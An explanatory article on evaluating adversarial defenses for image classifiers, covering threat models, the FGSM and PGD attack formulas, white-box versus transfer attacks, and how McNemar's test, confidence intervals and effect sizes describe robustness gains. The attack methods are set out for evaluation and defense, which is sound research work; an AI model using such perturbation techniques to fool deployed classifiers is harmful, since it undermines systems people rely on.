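# Statistical significance and practical size of robustness gains from adversarial defenses

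## What does it mean to say that a defense makes a model more robust?

An adversarial defense is a method for keeping a machine-learning model accurate when someone tampers with its inputs. The usual test case is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. To evaluate a defense, researchers attack a model with and without it and report both accuracies. Some also test whether the difference is statistically significant. How informative these results are depends on how much freedom the researchers gave the attacker and on what the accuracy figures and significance test measure.

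### Adversarial examples and the attacker's limits

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gets it wrong. A person looking at an altered image usually still sees the original object. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early cases to spam filters in 2004. Around 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to construct such inputs for neural networks.

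*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why such small changes are enough. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who shifts all n inputs by a small amount ε, each in the harmful direction, shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each change is too small to see, but the total grows with n. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so n is 3,072. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

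The attacker must be limited in some way, because otherwise they could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The threat model sets these limits by stating what the attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model. It can also state whether the attacker's goal is any wrong label or a particular one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

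The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. For images, the most common rule limits the change to each color value separately (the "max norm", written ℓ∞). Computers usually store a color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Eight steps is only about 3% of the full range, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image and choose whether to raise or lower each one.

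This budget is a convention. *RobustBench* (2021), a public ranking of defended models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, set it at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These thresholds come from earlier work and should leave a picture's true label unchanged. The CIFAR-10 entries that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from the ranking's March 2026 edition still use 8/255. Real attackers need not respect the cap, and Carlini and his co-authors concede that it matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a precise minimum standard because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

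### How FGSM and PGD find a perturbation

The two most common attacks in defense papers both use the loss, L(θ, x, y), which grows as the prediction of a model with parameters θ on the input x gets further from the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, and an attacker then changes x to raise it while keeping θ fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows whether a small increase or a small decrease in each color value would raise the loss.

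The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every value by the whole budget. At ε = 8/255, each value goes up or down by eight steps. For a simple linear classifier, this is the most damaging change the budget allows. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient can change as the picture does, so the direction computed at the original picture can be wrong eight steps away.

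Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose α is 2 on the 0–255 color scale and a color value starts at 120. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value climbs to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays at 128 because the projection cancels any move past the edge of the budget. If the sign flips on the way, the value moves back, which cannot happen in FGSM. Attackers usually begin from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack for training and testing defenses. Its CIFAR-10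 experiments used seven steps in training and up to twenty in testing.

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, so in their standard form they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model. The attacker can send the model inputs and learn from its outputs, and NIST notes that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer to the target.

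This knowledge made a large difference for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when they ran seven-step PGD on the network itself, to 64.2% when they computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training. The results therefore differed by up to 36 points for the same network and perturbation budget. These figures are from 2017 and don't describe the best current defenses.

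Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation as the norm, on the old security principle that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense being tested. Access to the weights alone does not make PGD with its default settings adaptive. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, treat the choice of loss function as the key part of designing such attacks.

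### The main families of defense

Most defenses belong to one of four families, and many papers combine them.

- Adversarial training: the developers generate adversarial examples while they train the model and teach it the correct labels for them.
- Input preprocessing or purification: a separate step, often a generative model, tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the picture. *NADD* (2026) is a recent example that uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.
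- Randomization: the system adds noise or random transformations to the input when it makes a prediction.
- Detection: the system tries to recognize a manipulated input and refuses to classify it.

Defenses can also be divided into empirical and provable ones, a distinction made in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). An empirical defense is supported only by test results, while a provable one comes with a mathematical guarantee but usually takes a lot of computation. Randomized smoothing, for instance, returns the label that a classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input, and for some inputs it can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes that label. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, and it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

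### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Under attack the word "accuracy" can mean two different things.

Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of inputs that no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify. For n test images it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

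The bracket equals 1 when the model f gives the right label to the perturbed image and 0 when it does not. The minimum runs over every allowed perturbation δ, so one successful perturbation is enough to turn an image's score from 1 to 0. "No change" is also an allowed perturbation, and worst-case robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. (Carlini and his co-authors write the same idea with a maximum in place of the minimum, because they average the loss and not the correct answers.)

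Nobody can compute this number by trying every permitted version of each image. At ε = 8/255, each color value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. More efficient exact methods exist, but Croce and colleagues note that they do not scale to large models.

Researchers report measured robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks they ran. An attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation that exists, so this figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations, and a weak attack makes it too high. With the same weights and perturbation budget, the network trained by Mądry and his co-authors had a measured robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. To get closer to the worst case, RobustBench uses AutoAttack,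 which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Provable methods give a lower bound, often a very conservative one.

Strictly speaking, a defense makes a model more robust if it raises worst-case robust accuracy under a stated threat model. The evidence for an empirical defense is almost always a rise in measured robust accuracy, which is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and may or may not reflect a rise in it. When measured accuracy is near zero, the two are nearly equal. Networks without an effective defense do fall that low. In the experiments of *CÆNL* (2026), a work on choosing which training images to label, the final networks classified at most one of 5,000 images correctly under attack. When measured accuracy is higher, the gap can be wide.

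Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise in accuracy from 10% to 50% is a gain of 40 points. The percentage change for the same rise is 400%. Eurostat's *Glossary:Percentage change* (2021) gives the formula, which is to divide the later number by the earlier, subtract one and multiply by 100. Writing "accuracy improved by 40%" for this rise confuses the two measures, because a 40% increase on 10% would give only 14%.

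### The statistical vocabulary

A null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test is used to challenge, usually that there is no real difference. For two models, it would be that both are equally accurate under attack on the wider pool of images that the test images came from.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there were no real difference. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 throws. A fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 4% of the time, so p is about 0.04. By custom, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less. The calculation assumes that the coin is fair, so the 4% is not the probability that it is fair. It also assumes that the throws were independent and that nobody picked this run out of many for looking striking. *Statistical tests, P values,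 confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that a p-value tests all of these assumptions together, and that a small one does not show which of them is wrong.

An effect size is a number that states how large a difference is, such as the gain in percentage points. *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* advises researchers to put it ahead of the p-value, since a p-value alone gives neither the size of an effect nor its direction. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is a range computed so that, over repeated sampling, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. If a coin lands heads in 15 of 20 throws, its estimated chance of heads is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. The interval excludes 50%, which casts doubt on the coin's fairness, but it is too wide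 to show how biased the coin is.

Trained people often get these definitions wrong. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. People in every group commonly mistook the p-value for the probability of a hypothesis, and statistical significance for practical importance.

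### The typical claim

From early on, the usual evidence for a defense has been a model's accuracy under attack before and after the defense is applied. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Trans-defense* (2025) reports that two standard image networks lose much of their accuracy under several attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and recover nearly all of it once a denoising step cleans the images.

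In an invented example, a team builds an image classifier and a defense for it, and runs PGD at ε = 8/255 on 1,280 test images. The model labels 128 of the attacked images (10%) correctly without the defense and 640 (50%) with it. The team applies McNemar's test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two versions labels correctly, and obtains a p-value below 0.001. In its abstract, the team reports a statistically significant improvement in robustness.

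## What does McNemar's test compute on 1,280 samples?

The invented team's abstract gives two accuracies, 10% and 50%, and a p-value. The p-value depends on how often the two models get the same images right, which the accuracies don't show. McNemar's test was designed for correlated proportions, meaning proportions that come from the same people or, here, the same images. An image that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gives two formulas for judging whether two such proportions differ, and notes that one of them is equivalent to a chi-square test.

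### The table of paired outcomes

For each of the 1,280 original images, the team records whether the undefended model labeled the attacked version correctly and whether the defended model did. Each image then belongs in one of four cells. In the invented example the counts are:

| | Defended model right | Defended model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model right | 100 | 28 (b) | 128 |
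| Undefended model wrong | 540 (c) | 612 | 1,152 |
| Total | 640 | 640 | 1,280 |

The totals match the published accuracies of 10% (128/1,280) and 50% (640/1,280). The discordant pairs are the 28 + 540 = 568 images that exactly one model gets right. The other 712 are concordant, with both models right or both wrong.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, because the concordant ones don't affect the difference in accuracy. The defended model gets 100 + 540 images right and the undefended one 100 + 28. Subtracting cancels the 100 shared successes and leaves c − b = 512 images, which is 40% of 1,280. The 612 shared failures are in neither count. If the models had instead shared 600 successes and 112 failures, with b and c unchanged, their accuracies would be 49% and 89%, but the gain would still be 40 points and the test would return the same p-value.

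### From coin tosses to the test statistic

If the two models are equally accurate on the wider population of images, a discordant image is as likely to fall in cell b as in cell c. With 568 discordant images, b then behaves like the number of heads in 568 tosses of a fair coin. Its expected value is 284, and its standard deviation, the typical distance from that value, is √568/2, or about 11.9. The observed b is 28, which is 256, or about 21.5 standard deviations, below the expected value.

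The same calculation for any b and c gives a distance of (b − c)/√(b + c) standard deviations. Its square is the usual test statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and there are enough discordant pairs, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Such a variable exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the invented example, the value is 512²/568, or about 461.5.

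*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies this formula to models tested on the same 1,445 prompts. The paper gives the usual reason for this choice, which is that a paired test is more likely to detect a real difference than one that treats the two accuracies as independent.

A smaller gain shows more clearly how much pairing can help. In an invented variant of the example, the undefended model classifies 616 attacked images correctly (48.1%) and the defended one 640 (50%), with b = 52 and c = 76. McNemar's statistic is 24²/128 = 4.5, and p is 0.034. A test that ignored the pairing would compare 48.1% with 50% as if they came from two separate sets of 1,280 images, and give a p-value of about 0.34. The models agree on 1,152 of the images, and the unpaired test counts the variation from those images as noise.

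### The four forms of the test

The chi-square distribution is continuous, while b and c are whole numbers. Statisticians have dealt with this mismatch in several ways. The continuity-corrected form, proposed by Edwards in 1948, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it:

$$\chi^2_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The exact form does without the approximation and adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. It takes the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one and doubles it to cover both directions:

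$$p_{\text{exact}} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

When one of the two discordant counts is zero, the p-value is easy to check by hand. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) compares two prompts for detecting manipulated face images. It finds 61 discordant pairs in favor of one prompt and none in favor of the other, and reports p = 8.67 × 10⁻¹⁹. This is the probability that 61 tosses of a fair coin all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁶¹.

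The mid-p form counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. When b and c differ, this amounts to subtracting that probability once:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = p_{\text{exact}} - \binom{b+c}{b}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The exact form is conservative because b can only be a whole number, which usually keeps the test's false positive rate below the nominal 5%. The mid-p form removes much of this conservatism.

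The traditional advice is to use the uncorrected statistic for large samples and the exact form for small ones. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) checked that advice by calculating how each form behaves in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level should wrongly report a difference (a type I error) at most 5% of the time. The uncorrected statistic exceeded this limit in 29% of the scenarios, but its highest rate was 5.37%. The exact form never exceeded the limit, but its average rate was only 2.0%, and the continuity-corrected form was about as strict. The mid-p form also stayed within the limit in every scenario, with an average rate of 3.5%.

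An overly conservative test needs more samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points, the uncorrected statistic needed 42 pairs on average, the mid-p form 43, the exact form 49 and the corrected form 50. Fagerland and colleagues therefore recommend the mid-p form in general, and the uncorrected statistic when slight violations of the 5% limit are acceptable. They advise against using the exact or corrected form in any situation. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI models, likewise notes that researchers often prefer the mid-p form for small to moderate samples.

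The choice can decide whether a result counts as significant. One of the real data sets that Fagerland and his co-authors reanalyzed covers 161 cancer patients before and after a treatment, with 6 discordant pairs in one direction and 16 in the other. The table lists its p-values alongside those for the two invented examples.

| Form of the test | 28 against 540 (invented) | 52 against 76 (invented) | 6 against 16 (patients) |
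|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected chi-square | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰² | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Continuity-corrected | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰² | 0.042 | 0.055 |
| Exact | 4.8 × 10⁻¹²⁴ | 0.042 | 0.053 |
| Mid-p | 2.5 × 10⁻¹²⁴ | 0.034 | 0.035 |

For the patients, two forms of the test give p-values just below 0.05 and two give p-values just above it. For the 40-point gain, the chi-square p-value is near 10⁻¹⁰² and the exact one is near 10⁻¹²³. They differ because the normal curve behind the chi-square form fits the coin-toss distribution well near the middle and badly at the extremes. The normal curve has no lower limit, but b cannot fall below zero, which is only 23.8 standard deviations below its expected value. The observed b is 21.5 standard deviations below, where the approximation makes the p-value far too large.

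This error has no practical consequence. Both p-values are far below any threshold in use, and both depend on the rest of the evaluation being sound. A bug in the attack code or a batch of mislabeled images is far more likely than one chance in 10¹⁰², so neither p-value realistically measures how certain the result is. Reporting "p < 0.001" is enough, and adding b and c lets readers run whichever form of the test they prefer.

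### How small a gain is already significant

The variant with b = 52 and c = 76 has close to the smallest gain that is significant. With 128 discordant pairs, a net gain of 24 images (1.9 percentage points) is significant in all four forms of the test. A net gain of 22 images gives a statistic of 3.78, just below the threshold for significance.

The net gain needed for significance depends on how often the models disagree. With 568 discordant pairs, as in the main example, it is 48 images, or 3.75 points. If the defended model got every image right that the undefended one did, six additional correct images (0.47 points) would give an exact p-value of 0.031.

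If a paper reports accuracies and a p-value but not the table, readers can still calculate a lower bound on the test statistic, because the number of discordant pairs cannot exceed the number of images. On 1,280 images, a net gain of D images gives an uncorrected statistic of at least D²/1,280. This bound exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, once D reaches 71. Every gain of about 5.5 points or more is therefore significant, however the two models' successes overlap.

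A gain from 10% to 50% is much larger than that. The undefended model gets 128 images right, so b is between 0 and 128, and c is always 512 more. The statistic is therefore between 341 and 512, and even 341 gives a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁵. These two accuracies on the same 1,280 images guarantee a significant result, so a reader could infer the team's "p < 0.001" without the test. To show how precisely it has measured the 40-point gain, the team would need a confidence interval.

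### The exact null hypothesis

The p-value refers to one particular null hypothesis: these two trained models are equally accurate under this attack procedure on the population that the test images came from. Write f_U for the undefended model, f_D for the defended one, and A(f, x, y) for the attacked image that the procedure produces against model f from an original image x with label y. The hypothesis is then

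$$\Pr\big[f_U(A(f_U,x,y))=y\big] \;=\; \Pr\big[f_D(A(f_D,x,y))=y\big]$$

where the probability is over images drawn from the population and over any random choices in the attack, such as PGD's starting point.

The two models are fixed, so the hypothesis concerns only the particular weights the team trained and does not cover variation between training runs.

The attack procedure A is also fixed, including the perturbation budget of 8/255, the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. Both sides of the equation are therefore robust accuracies under this particular attack, taken over the whole population instead of the 1,280 images. Worst-case robust accuracy would require replacing A with the most harmful permitted perturbation. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that PGD, as the team ran it, succeeds less often against the defended model. Testing a different attack requires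 a separate null hypothesis and a separate table.

The result applies to the population that the 1,280 images represent. If the team drew them at random from the CIFAR-10 test set, it extends to images collected in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent draws, which they may not be. In the face-image study with 61 discordant pairs, each of 40 people contributed three attack pairs, so the paper uses McNemar's test only as supplementary evidence.

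Two models can be equally accurate but make errors on different images. If b and c were both 200, the models would disagree on 400 images and the statistic would be zero. The test therefore can't distinguish a defense that corrects 200 errors and introduces 200 others from one that does nothing. The test is also two-sided, so the reader has to compare b and c to see which model did better. Because the null hypothesis is a difference of exactly zero, rejecting it does not establish a gain of 40 points or any other particular size.

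### Separate attacks or shared attacked images

In the formula above, the attack is run separately against each model. Each original photograph therefore has two attacked versions, one made to fool the undefended model and one made to fool the defended model. Their perturbations differ, but they can still form a pair because they share an original and a correct label. A pair is discordant when the attack succeeds against one model and fails against the other.

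Researchers can also make one set of attacked inputs and give it to both models. *CogniDir* (2025), which studies fake news detection when attackers post malicious comments, tests a model without robust training on attacked inputs, then tests the robustly trained model on the same ones. This looks like the cleaner comparison because the inputs are identical.

The test's meaning changes, however, if the team attacks the undefended model and reuses the images on the defended one. On the right-hand side of the equation, A(f_D, x, y) becomes A(f_U, x, y), and the null hypothesis becomes that both models are equally accurate on images made to fool the undefended one. The undefended model faces a white-box attack, while the defended model faces only a transfer attack by someone who does not know the defense exists. The defended model can therefore be more accurate on these images just because it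 makes different mistakes.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem for defenses that transform an image before classifying it. It notes that researchers commonly evaluate such defenses by transferring adversarial examples from the original model. If the defended model's weaknesses differ enough from the original's, it can appear robust while having adversarial examples of its own. In the paper's experiments, one model lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

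Even for a defense that works, the measured gain can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Testing Mądry and colleagues' network only on images made to fool an ordinary network would overstate the defense's gain by 36 points compared with attacking the defended network directly. McNemar's test cannot detect this, because the arithmetic is the same in both cases and the inflated gain would produce an even smaller p-value.

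Carlini and colleagues call defending against an attacker unaware of the defense an "absolute bare-minimum" and ask evaluators to give the attack access to the full defense, end to end. Tramèr and colleagues accept tests against unaware attackers only as a sanity check and recommend keeping the results out of a paper's main body. Shared images are appropriate when the threat model is a transfer attack, and the claim should then name that threat model. To claim white-box robustness, the team has to attack each model separately and should say so in the paper.

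McNemar's test needs one outcome per model for each image, so if the team runs several attacks, it has to combine their results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. This produces one 2×2 table with 1,280 pairs. If the team ran five attacks and entered every combination of image and attack as a pair, it would have 6,400 pairs from at most 1,280 independent images, and the p-value would be too small.

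Attack success rates can also leave two models' results unpaired. *CogniDir*, like many works, defines this rate as the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Two models rarely get the same clean inputs right, so their success rates cover different sets of images. Filling in McNemar's table requires both models' results on all 1,280 images.

### Why Dietterich recommended the test

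Machine-learning researchers who use McNemar's test often rely on Dietterich's 1998 paper, *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, which distinguishes finding the best classifier from finding the best learning algorithm. A company that builds an instrument for classifying blood cells wants the best classifier because the product will contain a finished model, whereas a company that sells an email program that keeps learning to filter junk mail wants the best learning algorithm because the program will train new classifiers after the sale. McNemar's test directly addresses the first question when there are two finished classifiers and a separate test set. For the second question, no test that Dietterich examined was strictly valid, and he compared five to see which was least flawed.

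Two of the five tests, McNemar's test and an unpaired test for the difference of two proportions, need only one training run per algorithm. The other three are t tests, which compare the average difference over several runs with its variation. In the resampled t test, the researcher splits the data at random many times, and trains and tests both algorithms on each split. In the cross-validated t test, the researcher divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. In the 5×2 cv t test, which Dietterich proposed, the researcher splits the data into halves five times. Each time, both algorithms train on one half and are tested on the other, then the halves are swapped, so each algorithm is trained ten times.

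Dietterich first measured type I errors in a simulation designed to be difficult. Two simulated algorithms had the same overall error rate, but one made more of its errors on the first half of the population and the other on the second half. A random sample with too many points from one half therefore made one algorithm look better. The unpaired test and the resampled t test reported differences too often, and the resampled t test got worse as the number of splits grew. Its type I error rate was so high that Dietterich concluded nobody should use it.

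The simulation left out the effect of training, so a second set of experiments used real algorithms: C4.5, which builds decision trees, and the nearest-neighbor method, which gives a new point the label of the closest training example. On each of three data sets, Dietterich handicapped the better algorithm until the two had the same average performance, which made the null hypothesis true. The cross-validated t test's false alarm rate was now up to twice the target. McNemar's test did not exceed the target in any of his experiments. He then eased the handicap to create real differences and measured each test's power to detect them. The cross-validated t test detected the most, and 5×2 cv did slightly better than McNemar's test.

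Dietterich recommended 5×2 cv when researchers can run an algorithm ten times, because it has slightly more power and directly measures variation due to the choice of training set. When they can run it only once, McNemar's test is the only one of the five with an acceptable type I error rate. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, found that the result of 5×2 cv could change with factors that should not affect it, and proposed a more stable version. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) extends McNemar's test, which conventionally relies on a single split, to repeated splits.

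Researchers who propose defenses have good reason to want a test that needs only one run, because adversarial training takes a lot of compute and ten runs can be impractical. But Dietterich's evidence comes from two simple algorithms and three data sets, with no attacker involved, and he called his conclusions tentative. He also said that researchers should apply McNemar's test to learning algorithms only if they believe that the choice of training data and the randomness in training make little difference. This condition matters for a paper that proposes a defense as a method for others to use, and a single training run cannot show whether it holds.

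## How large is the gain, and how should its size be stated?

The invented team's p-value is far below 0.001, but a gain of one point can also produce a p-value that small. A p-value depends on both the size of the gain and the number of images, so it doesn't show by itself how large the gain is. The team therefore has to report the size of the gain separately, with an interval around it.

### Why a p-value mixes size and sample

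McNemar's statistic can be rewritten so that both ingredients are visible. Let n be the number of images, d the gain as a fraction of them, (c − b)/n, and q the share of discordant images, (b + c)/n. Then

$$\chi^2 = n\cdot\frac{d^2}{q}$$

If the team tests ten times as many images and finds the same percentages, the statistic becomes ten times as large, even though the defense is no better. The table compares three invented results.

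| Images | b | c | Gain | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 | 250 | 1.0 point | 25 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 30 | 1 | 6 | 16.7 points | 3.6 | 0.125 (exact) |
| 1,280 | 28 | 540 | 40.0 points | 461.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰² |

Ranking these defenses by p-value would put the one-point gain well ahead of the 17-point gain, because the test on 10,000 images measured the small gain precisely. The test on 30 images was so imprecise that the second defense's true gain may be large or may not exist. If the second team found the same percentages on 300 images (b = 10, c = 60), its gain would still be 16.7 points, but its p-value would fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

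A large enough test set therefore makes any real difference statistically significant. If two models disagree on 4% of images, as in the first row, a gain of 0.1 percentage points becomes significant at about 154,000 images.

### The gain in points and its interval

The simplest way to state the gain is in percentage points. To find its uncertainty, we score each image +1 if only the defended model gets it right, −1 if only the undefended model does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, d = (c − b)/n, where c and b are the numbers of images scored +1 and −1, and n is the total number of images.

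The variance of the scores is the average of their squares, (b + c)/n, minus the square of their average. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured gain and the gain on the wider population of images:

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-\dfrac{(c-b)^2}{n}\,}}{n}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same calculation for comparing language models on a shared set of questions. The only difference is whether to divide by n or n − 1, which doesn't visibly change the results here.

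In the main example, c − b is 512, so the gain is 512/1,280, or 40 points, with a 95% interval from about 37.1 to 42.9. Subtracting 512²/1,280, or 204.8, from the 568 discordant images leaves 363.2, whose square root is 19.06. Dividing by 1,280 gives a standard error of 0.0149, or 1.49 points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the gain.

The interval on 10,000 images runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points. It excludes zero, consistent with the tiny p-value, and also excludes any gain a reader would call large. For the variant with b = 52 and c = 76, which was just significant at p = 0.034, the interval runs from 0.15 to 3.6 points. That defense could be nearly useless or could add several points, a range that the p-value alone doesn't show. As the number of images grows, the p-value of a real gain approaches zero, while the interval narrows around the true gain. Halving the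 interval's width takes four times as many images.

Readers can estimate the interval even if a paper leaves out b and c. With accuracies of 10% and 50% on the same 1,280 images, b must lie between 0 and 128, so the interval extends 2.7 to 3.6 points on either side of the 40-point gain. At its widest, it runs from 36.4 to 43.6 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 36.8 to 43.2. Accounting for the pairing narrows the interval only slightly here because the two models' successes are weakly correlated (0.19).

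### Small samples and extreme accuracies

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average over many independent observations is approximately normal. The approximation is poor with only 30 images. With b = 1 and c = 6, the formula gives an interval from 0.4 to 32.9 points, which excludes zero and seems to contradict the exact p-value of 0.125. Part of the discrepancy arises because McNemar's test assumes no difference and so omits the subtracted term in the standard error. The interval keeps that term, so its standard error is slightly smaller.

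Tango's and Newcombe's intervals are safer choices when b or c is small. Tango's interval contains every difference that a score test closely related to McNemar's test would not reject. On the 30 images, it runs from about −0.8 to 35.0 points, so it includes zero. Newcombe's interval combines separate intervals for each model's accuracy, allowing for their correlation. For 28 against 540, the choice of interval hardly matters, since Tango's also runs from 37.1 to 42.9 points.

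The simple interval is unreliable for accuracies close to 0% or 100%, even on large test sets, and undefended models under attack often have accuracies close to 0%. If a model gets one of 1,280 attacked images right (0.08%), the simple interval for its accuracy runs from −0.07% to 0.23%, even though an accuracy cannot be negative. If the model gets none right, the simple interval has no width, which would mean that the true accuracy is known to be exactly zero. The Wilson interval, which Newcombe's method starts from, runs from 0% to 0.3% in that case.

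The same problem affects tests of language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on the central limit theorem suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but are usually much too narrow on small, specialized ones. The paper's full title gives the minimum as "a few hundred datapoints", so 1,280 images are enough unless an accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

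### What ratios add and what they hide

Researchers can also express the gain as an odds ratio, which for paired data is c/b = 540/28 ≈ 19.3. Among the images that exactly one model gets right, the defended model is right 19.3 times as often as the undefended one. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, calculated on the log scale with a standard error of √(1/b + 1/c), runs from about 13 to 28.

Cohen's g measures how far the split among discordant images is from even:

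$$g = \frac{c}{b+c}-\frac{1}{2}$$

Cohen's g is 0.45 in the example, close to its maximum of 0.5. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.05 as small, 0.15 as medium and 0.25 as large.

The relative reduction in errors is the drop in errors divided by the undefended model's errors. The undefended model makes 1,152 errors and the defended one makes 640, so the reduction is 512 out of 1,152, or 44%.

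These measures can be misleading on their own, as a published comparison shows. *BrainFusionNet* (Chidambaram and Venugopal, 2026) compares a new classifier for brain scans with EfficientNet-B4, the standard network it was built on, using 1,600 unattacked images. The paper reports 19 images that only the new model gets right and one that only the baseline gets right. Here are the same measures for both comparisons.

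| Measure | Invented defense | BrainFusionNet against its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 40.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | 37.1 to 42.9 | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Odds ratio | 19.3 | 19 |
| Cohen's g | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Relative reduction in errors | 44% | 90% |

The two comparisons have almost the same odds ratio and Cohen's g, although one gain is about 36 times the other. Both measures exclude the images on which the models agree, so neither reflects how often the choice of model matters. The invented models disagree on 44% of the images and the brain-scan models on about 1%. The odds ratio is also unstable when one count is tiny. With counts of 19 and 1, its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 142, and if the 1 were a 0, the ratio would be infinite.

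The term "odds ratio" is also ambiguous. Accuracies of 50% and 10% correspond to odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so a reader who calculates the ratio from the published accuracies gets 9 instead of 19.3. Both figures are legitimate but measure different things, so a paper has to say which one it reports.

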